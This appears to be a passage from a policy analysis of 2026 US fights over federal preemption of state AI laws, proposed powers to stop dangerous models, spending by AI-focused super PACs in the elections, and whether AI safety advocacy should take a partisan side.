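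The reactions mostly followed these interests. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats in the House supported the draft, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. One of them, the Republican Erin Houchin, objected to "fifty different state laws". The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected any preemption of state power over AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes similar opposition from consumer advocates and House Democrats. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the draft.

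Groups worried about catastrophe were the most likely to accept the trade, but they split. Leicht liked the draft, while Brad Carson called restricting what states can do "a generational mistake". Carson is the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran the advertisements against Trahan.

Leicht thinks the groups that rejected the draft had chosen to wait for better terms and to commit themselves to the alliance that defeated the moratorium. Most of that alliance's other members would never give up state laws in exchange for rules that covered only catastrophic risks. The alliance's breadth made it effective at blocking the moratorium but unsuited to negotiating a replacement.

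The terms have improved since then, at least on paper. The draft was split into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, took over the rules on catastrophic risk.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duties | Safety plans and audits every six months | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Also covers AI that helps to build new models |
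| State laws | No state rules on how companies build models, for three years | No new state duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Stricter state laws survive |
| Progress | Authors split it into separate bills | No House vote | Full text not released |

Trahan's outline calls for "floor preemption", in which the federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones alone. The July bill would have set a ceiling instead. A floor can be hard to apply because it requires comparing two laws. If a state demands reports within 72 hours but covers fewer kinds of incident than the federal law, a court would have to decide which law is more protective.

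A floor would also remove most of what companies hoped to gain. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade association CCIA, wants a "harmonized national approach". His association estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI use. Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, would accept a common standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophes and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

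As of early December 2026, neither version had become law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January will have to start again. Rejecting the June draft may prove to be a mistake if a stricter bill can't pass.

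### Carson's two sticking points

Carson also co-founded Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation with money from Anthropic. In September 2026 he said supporters of a federal law might have to compromise on two issues to win votes from both parties. One was how easily the government could shut down a dangerous model. The proposals in Congress vary widely on this.

| Proposal | Power to stop a model |
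|---|---|
| Senate negotiations between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar | The government could reportedly ask a court to forbid a release |
| A House bill that requires outside evaluators | The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Trahan's outline | Federal officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards |
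| Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act | Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown |

A court order should appeal most to people who distrust regulators, because the government would have to produce evidence and the company could respond to it. It is also the slowest of these powers, and like any measure that restricts only releases, it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors could act faster, but they could also shut down a harmless model by mistake, at great cost to its owner.

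Carson's other issue was whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. A broader bill offers something to the unions, parents and populists who helped defeat the moratorium. It also gives more companies a reason to oppose it and legislators more clauses to argue about. A narrow bill avoids those arguments but has fewer committed supporters.

The FRONTIER Act offers a partial solution. It would be narrow, but it would leave states free to regulate employment, discrimination and harms to children. Groups that care about those subjects could keep existing state rules without having to win federal ones. This could make them neutral on the bill, which may be enough for it to pass if it has other supporters. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, thinks disclosure and outside audits could pass quickly because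 large developers and safety advocates both accept them.

### What the money bought in 2026

The alliances also competed for seats in Congress, mainly through super PACs, political funds that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election but may not coordinate with a candidate. Gage counts $72.3 million of spending by super PACs focused on AI, based on federal campaign-finance records up to 6 November 2026. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. These totals are provisional because the final reports were not due until December.

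| Network | Main sources of money | Approach | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Supported opponents of state regulation in both parties | Lost the three competitive general elections Gage lists, but won in safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Supported advocates of AI rules in both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
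| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Campaigned against candidates, mostly Republicans | Every target lost |

Anthropic's money supported candidates who wanted regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to Leading the Future, a network that opposed most of it. The network's backers argue that regulation protects established firms and helps China, and they want one federal law instead of many state laws.

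The populists' record looks the most impressive, since Gage counts all 11 of their targets as defeated. Only ten people lost, however, because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio appears on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in an election where Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44.

If each of those nine Republicans already had an 80% chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose 13% of the time without any help from the populists. With a 90% chance each, all nine would lose 39% of the time. The races were not independent, because the same national mood affected them all, so a clean sweep was more likely than these figures. Political groups also prefer to spend money where they think they can win.

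The other networks' results suggest that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. Leaving out safe seats, Gage names 16 candidates supported by Leading the Future, Public First or an allied pro-industry group called Alliance for a Better Future. All five Democrats won, and ten of the 11 Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by the industry's network, beat Republican Scott Singer, supported by the safety network. Party alone would have predicted the results for 15 of the 16 candidates, and the source of their AI money would have been a much weaker predictor.

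A better test would compare each candidate's result with those of similar candidates who faced no AI spending. If Republicans in comparable districts had lost six points since the previous election and the candidates the populists targeted had lost eight, the advertisements might account for up to two points. Even then, the groups might have chosen opponents who were already weaker than their districts suggested.

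Races between members of the same party avoid some of this difficulty. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost after Guardrails Alliance campaigned against him, which a national swing towards his own party can't explain. But in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost to the early favourite, Micah Lasher. Leicht puts the spending supporting Bores at $19 million and thinks the fight between the two networks achieved little beyond raising his profile. Two races can't establish much, but they don't suggest that AI money reliably decides elections.

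Voters seemed to care about the subject. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two issues and didn't measure how many people would have voted differently without them.

### Does partisan support do harm?

The Democratic victory intensified an older dispute about whether advocates should avoid becoming associated with one party. In an essay written before the election, Leicht argued that they should avoid it. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so legislators with very different politics must each be able to explain it to their own voters. A Republican who worries about AI may not want help from a network with close ties to Democrats, and a left-wing populist may refuse to deal with anyone funded by an AI lab.

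Leicht therefore wants many separate organisations, each with its own donors, allies and arguments. Opponents can easily describe a few large ones as a single faction and campaign against them. He accepts that his plan would produce more quarrels among people worried about catastrophe, but thinks this would be healthy because nobody yet knows which policy is best.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* recommends a stricter rule, that advocates should campaign for the AI laws they need but keep their opinions on issues like housing or the Middle East to themselves. It compares advocates who break this rule to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth and then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People would start to doubt that she believed in the asteroid.

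The essay's main evidence is climate change. Many American conservatives came to see saving the planet as part of a left-wing package, despite its potential appeal to everyone. Fossil-fuel companies funded decades of campaigning to encourage this view, and activists reinforced it by taking up other left-wing causes. The comparison only partly supports the warning, because AI companies will also pay to oppose costly rules, however disciplined the advocates are. The pattern isn't universal either. One reader noted that almost half of the prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support action on climate change.

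Another reader would rather ally with the left, which already wants to restrict AI. This reader thinks safety-minded people who avoided the left ended up working for the AI labs and helping them race. The essay's author replied that many people on the left think AI is a scam, so the allies would disagree about whether the technology is powerful.

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the worry about partisanship is mistaken. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), he argues that taking up a popular issue makes a politician look better without making the issue look worse. He says Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. When Sanders criticised Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing commentators said they disliked him but agreed with him.

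These examples show that partisan support does not always ruin a popular cause, but Lovely chose them to make that point, and climate change is a prominent example of the opposite. Voters can judge tariffs by the prices they pay, but most have no direct way to judge the risk of extinction. They may therefore rely more on politicians they trust, which would make partisan signals more influential.

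Polling doesn't yet settle the question. Pew recorded a fall in Republican concern about AI after 2023, but almost all of it had happened by 2025, before leading Democrats made AI a major issue. Democrats' support for regulation is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall. Trump's enthusiasm for the industry is a more plausible cause.

Lovely and Leicht disagree more about the danger than about what to do. Lovely also wants to fund right-wing groups that work on AI risk. He thinks Trump may be the only person who can bring about a pause, and that Trump will act only if the public cares much more about the issue. Many of the people with the largest audiences are partisan, so Lovely would welcome their help.

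Both of them have a point, given the numbers in Congress. Even if every Democratic senator supports a bill, it will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto will take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Supporters can build on the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is led by two Democrats and a Republican and which more than two dozen House members have joined. Carson predicts that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will support "a pause of some kind". If he is right, Republican voters who now favour regulation will have to decide whether they still want it when Democrats are campaigning for it.
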